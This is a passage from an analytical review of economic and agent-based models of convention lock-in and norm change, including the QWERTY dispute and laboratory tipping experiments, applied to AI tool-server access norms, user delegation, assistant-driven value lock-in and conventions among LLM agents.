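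Larger groups take far longer to switch conventions. Weidenholzer gives an example with 101 players and the same 60 per cent threshold, in which it takes 40 errors to leave the better convention and 60 to leave the risk-dominant one. At an error rate of 5 per cent, 40 simultaneous errors would take about $10^{25}$ rounds. At one round per second, that is more than ten million times the age of the universe. Kandori, Mailath and Rob made the same point about QWERTY, which has so many users that people switching independently would not replace it within any reasonable time.

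In these models, history determines which convention people follow in the short run, and risk dominance determines it in the long run. *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison 1993) points out that history largely determines what a large population does when everyone deals with everyone else. The long-run result is mathematically correct but may apply only after a period too long to matter to forecasters. The model does estimate how long a norm will last, but the estimate is hard to use because it depends so heavily on the error rate. Lowering that rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent multiplies the wait to leave open access by about 13,000, and nobody has measured how often operators "err" with anything like that precision.

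The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A security breach that frightens many operators in one week, or a developer's decision to change a default, would produce six changes at once. Either could end a norm in days, even if the table predicts that the norm would outlast civilisation.

### Which errors, and which rule of choice

The prediction that the risk-dominant convention wins depends on how people make errors. Bergin and Lipman, as summarised by Weidenholzer, observed that people may err more often when they are unhappy with how things are. Suppose operators under open access, who see more breaches, experiment in 10 per cent of rounds, while operators under control do so in 1 per cent. According to the table, open access then lasts about 6,800 rounds and control about 500,000. Control, the better convention, wins in the long run, although the payoffs are unchanged.

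Kim and Wong object that adding a third option can reverse the result, even if nobody would choose that option on purpose. Suppose an operator can also run a careless server, which always earns less than an open or controlled one. Suppose too that an open operator who deals with a careless one loses 30, while a controlled operator loses nothing. If one of ten open operators becomes careless by mistake, each of the others gets 8 × 3 − 30 = −6 in total from staying open and 0 from switching to control, so they switch. One mistake is now enough to end open access, instead of six, while restoring it still takes four.

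That example is closer to AI deployment than it may look. Rare accidents push the whole group towards control if a single badly run server can seriously harm everyone who connects without checks, but not if the damage stays with the careless operator.

Which convention wins also depends on how people choose. The calculations so far assume that each operator chooses the best reply to what the others are doing. Weidenholzer reviews models in which people copy whoever seems to be doing best, and these often lead to the convention that is better for everyone. In other models, people can move away from partners whose convention they dislike. Places that follow the risk-dominant convention then empty out, unless some people cannot leave. Operators may therefore be more likely to reach the better convention if they can choose which servers to deal with than if they must deal with all of them.

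### Neighbours shorten the wait

Most people deal with only a few others, and Ellison showed that this can greatly shorten the wait. Suppose the operators are in a ring and each deals only with its two neighbours. An operator with one open and one controlled neighbour gets 3 + 2 = 5 from being open and 0 + 4 = 4 from being controlled, so it chooses open.

If every operator starts out controlled and two neighbours become open by mistake, each has an open partner, so neither switches back. The operators on either side of the pair now have one open neighbour each, so they switch as well, and the open stretch grows by two operators every round. But a controlled operator keeps its choice only if both neighbours are controlled, so any controlled stretch inside an open ring shrinks from its edges. In a ring of 100 operators, leaving the open convention permanently takes at least 50 errors.

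If operators err in 1 per cent of rounds, two neighbours somewhere in a ring of 100 will err in the same round about once every hundred rounds, and the open convention will then spread around the ring within about 50 more. In a ring of 10,000, the first such pair appears almost at once and others form elsewhere, so nearly all operators have adopted the open convention after about 200 rounds. The wait no longer grows with the population. If all 10,000 operators dealt with one another instead, the number of rounds would have too many digits to write out.

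Young (2016), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, extended this result from rings to any network made up of small, close-knit groups, whose members deal mostly with one another. The groups must be close-knit in every part, not just on average, because otherwise a small patch of adopters can switch back, starting at its edges, before it has grown large enough to spread. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, similarly found that change is slow in highly connected networks with many distant links and fast in sparse ones where people deal only with those nearby.

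Which case applies probably depends on the deployment norm. A public tool server has to work with client applications from anywhere, so its operators face something like the whole population, and an early access norm could last a long time. Staff in one company's engineering team, who copy each other's settings for a coding agent, look more like a close-knit group. A norm among them could change in weeks, though not necessarily for the better, since in the ring model the worse convention spreads.

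Young gives another reason why the long run need not favour what is best for the group. Suppose two types of computer are on sale, and each person has four neighbours. Type A is worth 8 to its owner because it is easy to use, plus 1 for each neighbour who also has A. Type B is worth 4 for each neighbour who has it, and nothing otherwise. Everyone gets 16 if all own B and 12 if all own A, yet in the long run most people own A, because they consider what they will gain from matching their neighbours but ignore what the neighbours will gain.

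### Small steps and switching costs

A shift from one convention to another also takes less time if a population can settle at points in between. *Basins of Attraction* (Ellison 2000) compares this to a mouse evolving into a bat. If a wing needed ten mutations at once, it would take almost forever to evolve. If each mutation alone helped the animal, or did no harm, the ten could come one at a time.

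*Rapid Evolution under Inertia* (Norman 2007) concludes from this that a switching cost can make a convention easier to leave. Suppose that in the ten-operator example, no operator changes on purpose unless it gains more than 1 per dealing. If all ten start out controlled and three become open by mistake, those three would each gain only 0.89 by going back, so they stay open. The other seven have no reason to move either. Further mistakes can then add up one at a time. Once six operators are open, the remaining four would each gain 1.33 by joining them, so they switch too.

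The group therefore needs three simultaneous errors instead of four. At an error rate of 5 per cent, the average wait for this falls from about 970 rounds to 87, though in about half of these attempts the group slips back before completing the switch. Leaving open access also becomes easier, taking five simultaneous errors instead of six, but that is still more than three, so open access remains the long-run favourite.

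This is in tension with David's third condition, that hard-to-reverse investments hold a system in place, but both can be right. Switching costs protect an existing norm by stopping people from switching for a small advantage, but they also stop people who have tried an alternative from switching back. In Norman's model, the cost doesn't affect how often people make mistakes. He shows that the result still holds if higher costs make mistakes somewhat rarer, but not if they make them much rarer. An operator who would have to rewrite its software to try logins is unlikely to try them by accident.

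### Committed minorities

Some people and companies make their choices regardless of what others do. A company might require logins on every server because its regulator insists. Such people and companies can change a convention without a run of errors.

The figures below are average waits in the ten-operator game when some operators are committed to control and never change. The error rate is 5 per cent, and waits are counted as before.

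| Operators committed to control | Wait for enough errors to end open access | Wait for enough errors to end control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 363,000 | 970 |
| 2 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 270 | 5,200 |

With two operators committed to control, open access and control are equally durable, because ending either one takes four errors by other operators. A third committed operator makes control the favoured convention in the long run. Without errors, the committed group would have to be much larger, because the other operators switch to control only once six of their nine partners have.

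The best-known result on committed minorities gives a much smaller figure. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) models people who hold one of two opinions, or both for a time. At each step, a speaker voices an opinion to a listener. If the listener already holds that opinion, both people keep only that one; otherwise, the listener adds it. Everyone starts with opinion B except a small group that holds A and never changes.

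When this group makes up less than about 10 per cent of the population, the time until everyone holds A grows exponentially with population size, so in a large population B effectively lasts forever. Above 10 per cent, the time grows only with the logarithm of population size, so even a very large population changes quickly. The share of the population that still holds only B drops abruptly at this threshold, from about 65 per cent just below it to eventually zero just above it.

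People in this model can change their minds freely, and Xie and colleagues recommend it for cases where switching is easy, so the 10 per cent figure doesn't apply to operators who would have to rebuild their software. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, reports thresholds between 10 and 40 per cent when people differ in how committed they are. In laboratory groups, the threshold has been about 25 per cent.

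Where committed people sit in the network can matter more than how many there are. Mistry, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus*, found that a minority who communicate a great deal can tip a population with about a tenth as many people as a random minority needs. Tipping is harder when the population is divided into separate communities.

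Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, measured the effect of network position in simulated populations of 10,000 AI agents, whose behaviour came from four language models. Pairs of agents tried to agree on one of two words. All agents began with the same word, except for a committed group that always used the other. In the most unequal network, a few agents (the hubs) had many more connections than the rest. To change the convention there, the committed group typically needed 3 per cent of the population if its members were the hubs, 16 per cent if they were placed at random, and 35 per cent if they were the least connected agents.

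These agents chose between words such as "tall" and "short", with no money or security at stake, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many operators it would take to change an access norm. The ordering is more likely to apply to access norms, because it held in every condition tested. In a market for AI tools, the hubs would be the few client applications that most servers have to support. If those applications stopped connecting to open servers, a forecast based on the number of operators who favour logins would miss the change.

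## Have the models held up in experiments and markets?

The main historical evidence for lock-in is a single case, the QWERTY keyboard, and economists have argued about it since 1985. In more recent laboratory experiments, some groups abandoned an inferior option every time, while others never managed to agree on the better one.

### The QWERTY dispute

David claimed that the typewriter industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts soon appeared. One of these, the Ideal keyboard, had a home row of ten letters that could spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Between 1895 and 1905, its main makers began offering QWERTY too. David cited a layout that August Dvorak patented in the 1930s as evidence that a better one existed. According to US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched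 to it would repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak's layout. They obtained a copy of the Navy report and later described its flaws in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in the magazine *Reason*. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines, and their average speed rose by 75 per cent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. A comparison group of 18 typists, who got extra training on QWERTY, improved by 28 per cent. But the Navy calculated the Dvorak typists' gain from their first and last test scores, and the QWERTY typists' gain from the averages of their first four and last four. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four scores by itself cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

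Dvorak also had a financial interest in the result, since he owned the patent. Earle Strong, who tested the layout for the US government in 1956, reported that Dvorak had run the Navy experiment himself. In Strong's test, ten typists needed more than 25 days of training on the Dvorak keyboard, at four hours a day, to regain their old QWERTY speeds. They then trained alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster.

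Three other studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite found Dvorak typists 2.3, 5 and 6.2 per cent faster. At 5 per cent, a typist needs 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work, to make up for 100 hours of retraining. At 2.3 per cent, it takes more than two years. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, drew a different conclusion from the same figures. He argued that in a competitive market even a small advantage should normally be enough to displace a rival, so something must have protected QWERTY.

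David largely declined to argue about the keyboard itself. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (David 1999), he argued that the idea of path dependence would survive even if QWERTY were the best layout available. He also argued that the burden was on his critics to show that the market had picked the best option, because economic theory gives no reason to presume that it does when adopters benefit from one another's choices.

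The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why no insurance company with 3,000 typists had found it profitable to change keyboards. David called this circular, because in this kind of market failure switching is unprofitable for any one firm. His objection is convincing for a small office that hires trained typists, but weaker for an employer large enough to retrain its whole staff. The US government was that large, and it considered adopting Dvorak's layout in the 1950s but dropped the idea after Strong's test.

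Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that the QWERTY layout was deliberate. In early typewriters, each key swung a metal bar up to the paper, and neighbouring bars tended to jam if struck in quick succession. The inventor, Christopher Sholes, gave neighbouring bars letters that seldom occur together in English. A typist copying a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have struck neighbouring bars in succession only 146 times on Sholes's layout, but 2,358 times on Dvorak's. QWERTY was therefore the better layout for the machines of its time. Galbraith and Kay think it has lasted because later layouts offer too little improvement to be worth the trouble of switching. They point out that computers let anyone rearrange the keys for free, but hardly anyone does.

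The jamming figures are strong evidence that Sholes chose the layout for a reason. They also support David's argument more than Galbraith and Kay acknowledge. Typewriters with a different mechanism took over from about 1900, so the layout has outlived the 1870s problem it solved by more than a century. The option to remap keys for free is weak evidence that nobody would prefer another layout, because a QWERTY typist would still have to relearn typing and would find QWERTY on shared computers.

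QWERTY is good evidence that early choices can last, which is only first-degree path dependence. Nobody has shown that typists would gain much by all switching together, so it is poor evidence of inefficient lock-in.

### A head start in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid the argument over which option is better by setting the payoffs themselves. Hossain and Morgan (2009) did this with two competing platforms in *The Quest for QWERTY*. According to HKUST (2010), the university where Hossain worked, 80 participants played in markets of four. Each market had two players of each of two types, like two buyers and two sellers choosing where to trade. Players earned more when the other type was on their platform and less when the other player of their own type was.

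Each market lasted 15 periods. In the first five, only one platform was open, usually the inferior one. In each later period, all four players chose a platform at the same time. Each participant played in three markets, and there were 60 markets in all.

Every market moved to the superior platform. When that platform also cost more to join, it took four periods to reach a 90 per cent share. The economist Tyler Cowen concluded in *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (Marginal Revolution, 2009) that the theory of getting stuck "probably should be laid to rest".

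Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway, giving 48 the original payoffs and 60 a version with one number changed. The table shows some of the payoffs in one of their two games, after subtracting the fee for joining a platform.

| Where the player is | Superior platform | Inferior platform | Inferior platform, changed version |
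|---|---|---|---|
| With all three others | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With both players of the other type, but without the rival of their own type | 10 | 8 | 19 |

The change affects only a player who stays on the inferior platform after their rival has left. Staying was already the right choice in that situation, since a player who followed the rival would get 1. A rational player should therefore act as before.

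With the original payoffs, Heggedal and Helland got almost the same result as Hossain and Morgan. In each student's last market, the superior platform's share averaged 97 per cent once both platforms were open. With the changed payoffs, it averaged 36 per cent.

The likely reason is that the change rewards people for staying behind. If all four players are on the inferior platform and one leaves for the better one, that player gets 1, and the rival who stayed gets 19. Heggedal and Helland found that players' choices fitted a simple learning rule of repeating whatever had paid well. Risk dominance did not explain the results, because in one of the two games the superior platform was risk-dominant both before and after the change, and players still failed to agree on it.

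The students did not get locked in to the inferior platform either. With the changed payoffs, they kept switching without ever settling. In the last market, 27 per cent of players switched platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4 per cent with the original payoffs. But a head start for the inferior platform made players about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the superior one under the changed payoffs, and about 9 points less likely under the original ones, though the second estimate is less certain.

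The two experiments suggest that a forecast can depend on payoffs that nobody has yet been able to observe. Suppose two competing tool servers are both open and one starts to require logins. The other picks up every client application that cannot log in. The value of gaining those applications may determine whether logins spread, but a forecaster cannot measure it while both servers are open.

Neither experiment closely matches Arthur's model. The economist Tom Bozzo made this point in a 2009 blog post about Hossain and Morgan's paper. In that experiment, payoffs depended on the current period and not on past adoptions, they had a ceiling, and the same four players chose every time. But Bozzo mistakenly said that the game has only one stable outcome. Heggedal and Helland count three for each set of payoffs, including one in which everybody stays on the inferior platform.

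In such small groups, a player also lost little by moving first. With the payoffs in the table, a player who moves alone from the inferior platform to the superior one gets 1 instead of 7, a loss of 6. If the other three follow in the next period, everyone gets 9 instead of 7, and the first mover recovers the loss in three periods. The players have no code to rewrite or customers to lose. An operator that benefits from moving only after thousands of others follow is in a much worse position.

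A later experiment is closer to the tool-server example, in which some operators prefer open access and others prefer logins. In *Competing Matchmakers*, Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found that markets always tipped to one platform when it was more efficient. When the platforms suited different people and neither was better overall, they often coexisted. This looks like Arthur's case in which returns level off, which makes sense because the game's payoffs have a ceiling.

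### Replacing an established norm

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a committed minority can overturn a convention in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they set up ten online groups of about 20 people and paid them to agree on a linguistic norm. Participants worked in changing pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on a different one.

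Minorities below about 25 per cent failed, and those at or above it won over most of the group. In one case, a single extra confederate made the difference, much as replacing one person decides whether there is a riot in Granovetter's two crowds. A forecaster who slightly misjudges the size of the minority could therefore get the outcome completely wrong.

Ten groups are too few to estimate the threshold precisely, and other work suggests that it varies. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, simulated populations of 1,000 changed convention within 150 steps when more than 25 per cent were committed to the new one. Below 19 per cent, they had not changed after 50,000 steps. Between 19 and 25 per cent, the delay depended on how many people were inclined to try new things. *Multistability, intermittency, and hybrid transitions in social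 contagion models on hypergraphs* reports a threshold as low as 0.3 per cent for changes in English and Spanish usage. Forecasters therefore have little reason to trust Centola's figure when applying it to a deployment norm.

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, did better at prediction. They gave groups a norm to follow, then gradually changed people's preferences so that a growing number would gain from a new norm. Anyone who departed from what the others did was penalised. A threshold model correctly predicted whether and how norms would change in 96 per cent of the groups.

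The model did this well partly because the experimenters knew everyone's payoffs. Outside the laboratory, people's preferences are hard to observe. In *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a column about the experiment, Andreoni and colleagues explain that it is hard to tell whether an existing norm still reflects what people want and isn't due to change, or no longer does and may be about to tip or need a push.

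Some groups kept a norm that had become harmful. When participants could set the penalty for non-conformity themselves, they set it too high. A higher penalty makes a norm harder to replace. Suppose an operator gains 3 by requiring logins but, whether or not it requires them, loses a fixed amount for each operator that does the opposite, up to 4 if all the others do. Requiring logins is then the better choice once about 13 per cent of the others do so. If the maximum penalty is 20, the threshold rises to about 43 per cent.

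According to a summary on The Living Library, a website about public policy research, groups often failed to make a beneficial change because people wanted to avoid the costs of the transition. People who started a change tended to tolerate risk and dislike conformity more than others did.

### Early popularity

The experiments so far rewarded people for matching others. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, studied what happens when people only see what others have chosen. On a website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

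Every count started at zero, so the eight worlds differed only by chance and by the copying that followed. Popular songs were more popular in these worlds than among visitors who saw no counts, and unpopular songs were less popular. Which songs succeeded also varied from world to world. One song ranked 26th among visitors who saw no counts, first in one world, and 40th in another.

Quality still limited the effect of luck. The songs people liked best without seeing any counts rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts (2008) reversed the counts, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. Most songs kept some of their false popularity or unpopularity, but the very best songs recovered over time.

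A forecaster could use this result to rule out options that hardly anyone likes, but not to pick a winner among the rest. Salganik and colleagues could measure how much luck mattered because they ran the same market eight times. The early market for AI tool servers ran only once, so nobody can tell whether its leading practice would have led in another run.

### A database that shipped open

The developer of MongoDB, a widely used database program, tightened a default that many people already relied on. Early versions accepted connections from any computer that could reach them and required no password unless the operator set one. From 2014, the main Linux packages by default accepted connections only from the machine they ran on. Around the end of 2017, the developer extended this default to all its releases.

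John Matherly, the founder of Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, counted about 30,000 open MongoDB databases in July 2015 and about 35,000 that December. Many ran version 3.0, which came out after the packages had adopted a safer default. Matherly concluded that a lot of operators were overriding it. This is a plausible choice for someone who runs a database and a website on separate machines, because the new default stops the two from connecting.

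In early 2017, attackers wiped tens of thousands of these databases and left ransom demands. In July 2020, six years after the first change of default, the technology site ZDNet reported that one attacker had left ransom notes on 22,900 databases that had no password, about 47 per cent of all MongoDB databases reachable from the internet.

The 47 per cent overstates how many operators kept the old practice, because the total excludes databases that follow the new default and so do not accept connections from the internet. The number of open databases also seems to have fallen after 2015, although the attacks may have contributed as much to this as the new default did.

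This was probably not the kind of lock-in Arthur describes, because an operator who sets a password loses nothing if other operators have not set one. The practice more likely persisted because operators had never looked at the setting, or had changed it to get something working and then forgotten it. The developer could change the default for every new installation, but existing installations stayed open until their operators upgraded them or attackers found them.

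### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

Agent-based models can reproduce many of these patterns, but that is a weak test because quite different models can reproduce the same history. Suppose 13 of the first 20 tool server operators choose open access and 7 choose logins. The table compares four explanations for open access's lead of six, using the payoffs from the earlier example of Arthur's model and assuming that the lead has never been larger.

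| Model | Chance of this exact sequence of choices | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur's model, where each server adds 0.5 to the payoff of the next one of its kind | 1 in 1.05 million | Open access wins with a probability of 92%; lock-in takes 11 more adoptions on average |
| Arthur's model, where each server adds 0.05 | 1 in 1.05 million | Open access wins with a probability of 46%; lock-in takes about 3,000 more adoptions on average |
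| No copying; 65% of operators prefer open access | 1 in 420,000 | The share of open servers stays near 65% |
| The basic urn, starting with one ball of each colour | 1 in 1.6 million | The share settles, probably somewhere between 45% and 80% |

The two versions of Arthur's model fit these 20 decisions equally well, because in both, operators follow their own preferences until a barrier is reached. No statistical method could choose between them from these data, yet one gives open access twice the chance of winning that the other does. The other two models fit about as well, and neither predicts that one practice will exclude the other. More data would separate the models, but by the time there was enough, one practice would usually have locked in already under the first version, and a forecast would be of little use.

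A stricter test is to fit a model to one period and see how well it predicts a later one. *Empirically grounded agent-based models of innovation diffusion* (Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2019) reviews agent-based models of how innovations spread and finds serious weaknesses in how researchers calibrate and validate them. For example, researchers often judge a model by the data they used to fit it.

Some models have passed the stricter test of predicting data that were not used to build them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2016) modelled how households in San Diego County adopt rooftop solar panels. They estimated the model's rules from records of individual households and found that it predicted the trend well in later adoptions they had held back. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (2023), Poledna and colleagues simulated the Austrian economy and forecast growth and other totals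 about as accurately as standard economic models.

Both models relied on long, detailed records from before the period they forecast. A similar model of tool servers would need data on when each operator chose an access practice, what the alternatives were at the time, and which other servers the operator could see. The solar panel model also forecast how quickly people would adopt something new. Predicting how long a norm will last requires forecasting when people will give it up, and a model fitted only to the years in which a practice was spreading has no examples of people abandoning it.

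## What do the models built for AI add?

Since 2024, several researchers have adapted these models to AI. In most of the new models, the adopters are people who use AI. In some they are AI agents, and in very few they are the firms that develop or deploy AI. The type of adopter matters because a developer can change its software with an update but cannot change its users' habits that way.

### Users who stop checking

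In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Angjelin Hila adapts Arthur's equation to people who can either delegate a task to an AI system or check its work. The payoff from delegating, when $n_A$ people delegate, is

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A, \qquad \frac{\partial P_A}{\partial n_A} < 0.$$

Here $P_A$ is the quality of the result, $C_A$ is the effort it takes, and $r$ is what each person gains from every other person who does the same. Quality per unit of effort takes the place of the fixed natural preference in Arthur's model. The second expression means that quality falls as more people delegate. Hila expects this because errors that nobody catches will pile up, and because people will lose the ability to judge the work. (The formula has quality falling from the first user, although the text allows it to rise until adoption passes some threshold.)

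Hila gives no payoff for checking, so suppose that it has the same form as the payoff for delegating. There are 100 people. Delegating takes 1 unit of effort and gives a quality of $9 - 0.06\,n_A$. Checking takes 2 units and always gives a quality of 10, or 5 per unit of effort. Each person gains 0.03 for every person who makes the same choice, including themselves.

| Situation | Payoff |
|---|---|
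| Delegating while everyone else checks | 8.97 |
| Checking, like everyone else | 8.00 |
| Delegating, like everyone else | 6.00 |
| Checking while everyone else delegates | 5.03 |

Each person's payoff is 0.97 higher from delegating than from checking, however many others delegate. Everyone therefore delegates and gets a payoff of 6, though each would get 8 if they all checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as Hila says, so delegating becomes the norm even without an early lead. If the 100 people agreed to check, each would soon be tempted to go back to delegating.

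The equation can also produce true lock-in. If $r$ is 0.05 instead of 0.03, each person gets 10 when everyone checks and 8 when everyone delegates, and delegating is the better choice only if at least 26 others do it. A group that agreed to check would now keep checking. But if people choose one at a time, the first gets 8.99 from delegating and 5.05 from checking, so the first person delegates and the rest follow.

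Hila uses "lock-in" for both situations, but they call for different remedies. If a developer cuts the effort of checking from 2 to 1.6 by putting a source next to every claim, checking becomes the better choice at $r = 0.03$ whatever others do. At $r = 0.05$, a lone checker among delegators still gets only 6.30 instead of 8, and the effort would have to fall to about 1.25 before anyone switched. A developer can influence these users' habits, but how much it must reduce the effort depends on how much people gain from doing what others do. Hila doubts that developers will try very hard, because they earn money from use and so have a reason to make answers look trustworthy even when users cannot easily verify them.

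The paper argues for this mechanism without testing it on data or in a simulation. It also describes two other possible outcomes. In one, a persistent minority of careful users prevents complete delegation. In the other, institutions impose rules on how people use AI and disclose that use. The equations do not predict which of the three outcomes will occur.

### Assistants that hold on to the past

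A personal assistant that learns what its user values may also slow any change in those values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people, each with an assistant. A person's values, $V$, are a point in a 60-dimensional space, with 40 dimensions for values relevant to the whole society and 20 for those of a local community. The "environment", $E$, is another point in that space, representing the values that would serve the person best under current conditions. It drifts slowly and sometimes jumps.

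At each step, the assistant updates its record of the user's values, $M$, and the user's own values shift:

$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t$$

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + 0.05\,(E_t - V_t) + \alpha\,(M_t - V_t) + 0.05\,(\bar V_t - V_t) + \text{noise}$$

The user learns from the environment and is drawn towards both the assistant's record of their values and the average of their neighbours' values, $\bar V$. The paper calls $\alpha$ "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant pulls the user towards the recorded values. The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how quickly that record updates to match the user's values. Both $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1 by default.

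In one experiment, Tomašev and colleagues suddenly moved the environment by 0.8 and counted the steps until average wellbeing returned to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer as $\alpha$ increased, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. In another, they moved the environment by 1.5 and tracked recovery for 120 more steps. People with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly, while those with $\alpha = 0.5$ were still far behind at the end. The slower group also kept using their assistants. People in the model stop using an assistant when its record no longer matches their values, but here the record and the values still matched because both were out of date.

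The table gives estimates from the equations of how long people take to close half the gap after a jump, and how far they trail an environment that drifts at a constant speed.

| Pull of the assistant ($\alpha$) | Learning rate ($\lambda$) | Steps to close half the gap | Steps behind a steady drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 14 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 25 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 | 40 |

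This "value lock-in", as the paper calls it, is a delay. Tomašev and colleagues prove that in their basic model the effects of any jump eventually die away. With the default settings, the group with $\alpha = 0.5$ would have closed about 63 per cent of the gap by the end of the run and the rest later. History determines how fast people reach the new values but not where they end up, so the process isn't path-dependent in David's sense.

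History does have a lasting effect in an extension of the model where institutions also adapt to what people currently value, so that users and the environment move towards each other. Suppose they move at equal speeds after the environment jumps by one unit, and no further outside push follows. Without assistants, they meet halfway. With assistants, at $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, they settle only a seventh of the way towards the new position, because the assistants' old records keep pulling users back while institutions adapt to users.

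The users are the adopters here, but the developer controls the assistant. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.5 for everyone would remove most of the delay shown in the table. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that an assistant should weaken its pull when its user has fallen behind, though it would have to judge what counts as "behind". They acknowledge that the model treats every change in the environment as one worth following. A strong pull towards past values could protect people if the change were, say, an erosion of human rights.

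The paper also models a developer that builds in its own values, as a fixed point that pulls on every assistant's record. Two groups whose environments are at +1 and −1 would normally settle at those values if they had no contact with each other. If the developer's point is at 0 and pulls on the records as strongly as users do, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5 under the default settings. The paper doesn't study what happens when a developer moves its point, but in these equations, moving it would shift all users in the same direction. Arthur's model leaves out this kind of central revision.

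### Beliefs that come back as evidence

A similar loop can run through a single AI system that many people share. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a group in which each person collects evidence about an unknown quantity. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence twice.

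Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI system gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the system's report, where 1 means full trust. With $N-1$ people and one AI system, the group settles on a false belief whenever

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1.$$

Above this threshold, each time opinions pass from people to the AI system and back, old evidence gains more weight than new evidence can offset, so chance errors in the earliest observations are never corrected. A group of 100 people crosses the threshold if both weights are slightly above 0.1. Qiu and colleagues note that larger groups don't necessarily cross it more easily, because people tend to give less weight to each opinion in a large crowd.

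They ran the model 15 times at each of three settings. When the product was 0.9, beliefs approached the truth, and when it was 1.1, every run ended at a false value. As in Arthur's model, a forecaster who knew the weights could predict that a group would lock in, but not which belief it would settle on.

Qiu and colleagues define lock-in as irreversible, but in their equations it depends on the two weights staying where they are. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.1 and $\lambda_2$ is 0.2, the product for 100 people is 2. If the developer cut $\lambda_1$ to 0.04, the product would fall to 0.8, the weight of old evidence would shrink on every trip, and new observations would gradually correct the group's belief. The developer controls $\lambda_1$ because it decides how strongly the system learns from its users. It has much less control over $\lambda_2$, which is how far people trust the answers.

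The paper's simulation replaces the numbers with written opinions. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline would be good for young people. In each round, the authority summarised everyone's opinions and the people revised theirs. On all four topics, opinions that had been spread across a scale from 0 to 1 gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 over 200 rounds.

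The agents had instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence during the run. The simulation therefore shows that opinions converge when everyone defers to the same summary, but not whether the agreed opinion would survive contrary evidence, as lock-in would require.

Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a year of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a website. They measured the diversity of the ideas in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Diversity fell over the year among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, as expected if there is a feedback loop through training data. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, updates were associated with lower diversity in all six versions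 of the analysis, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence, because they can't rule out other causes that coincided with the updates. A narrower range of topics also doesn't mean that anyone's views have become harder to change. If the effect is real, it suggests that one developer's update can change the behaviour of many users within weeks, and the next update might change it again.

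### Conventions among AI agents

AI agents can also be the adopters. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents running on the same language model play a game like the one Centola used with people. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a wider group.

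Every population settled on one letter. Populations running on three of the four language models did so within about 15 rounds, while those running on the oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agreed at a similar speed.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no preference between them. For example, agents running on Llama 3.1 that had to choose between Q and M, with no history, chose M 51 per cent of the time, which is consistent with chance. By the third round, they chose it 56 per cent of the time, because they reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Differences like this add up over many rounds until the whole group uses M.

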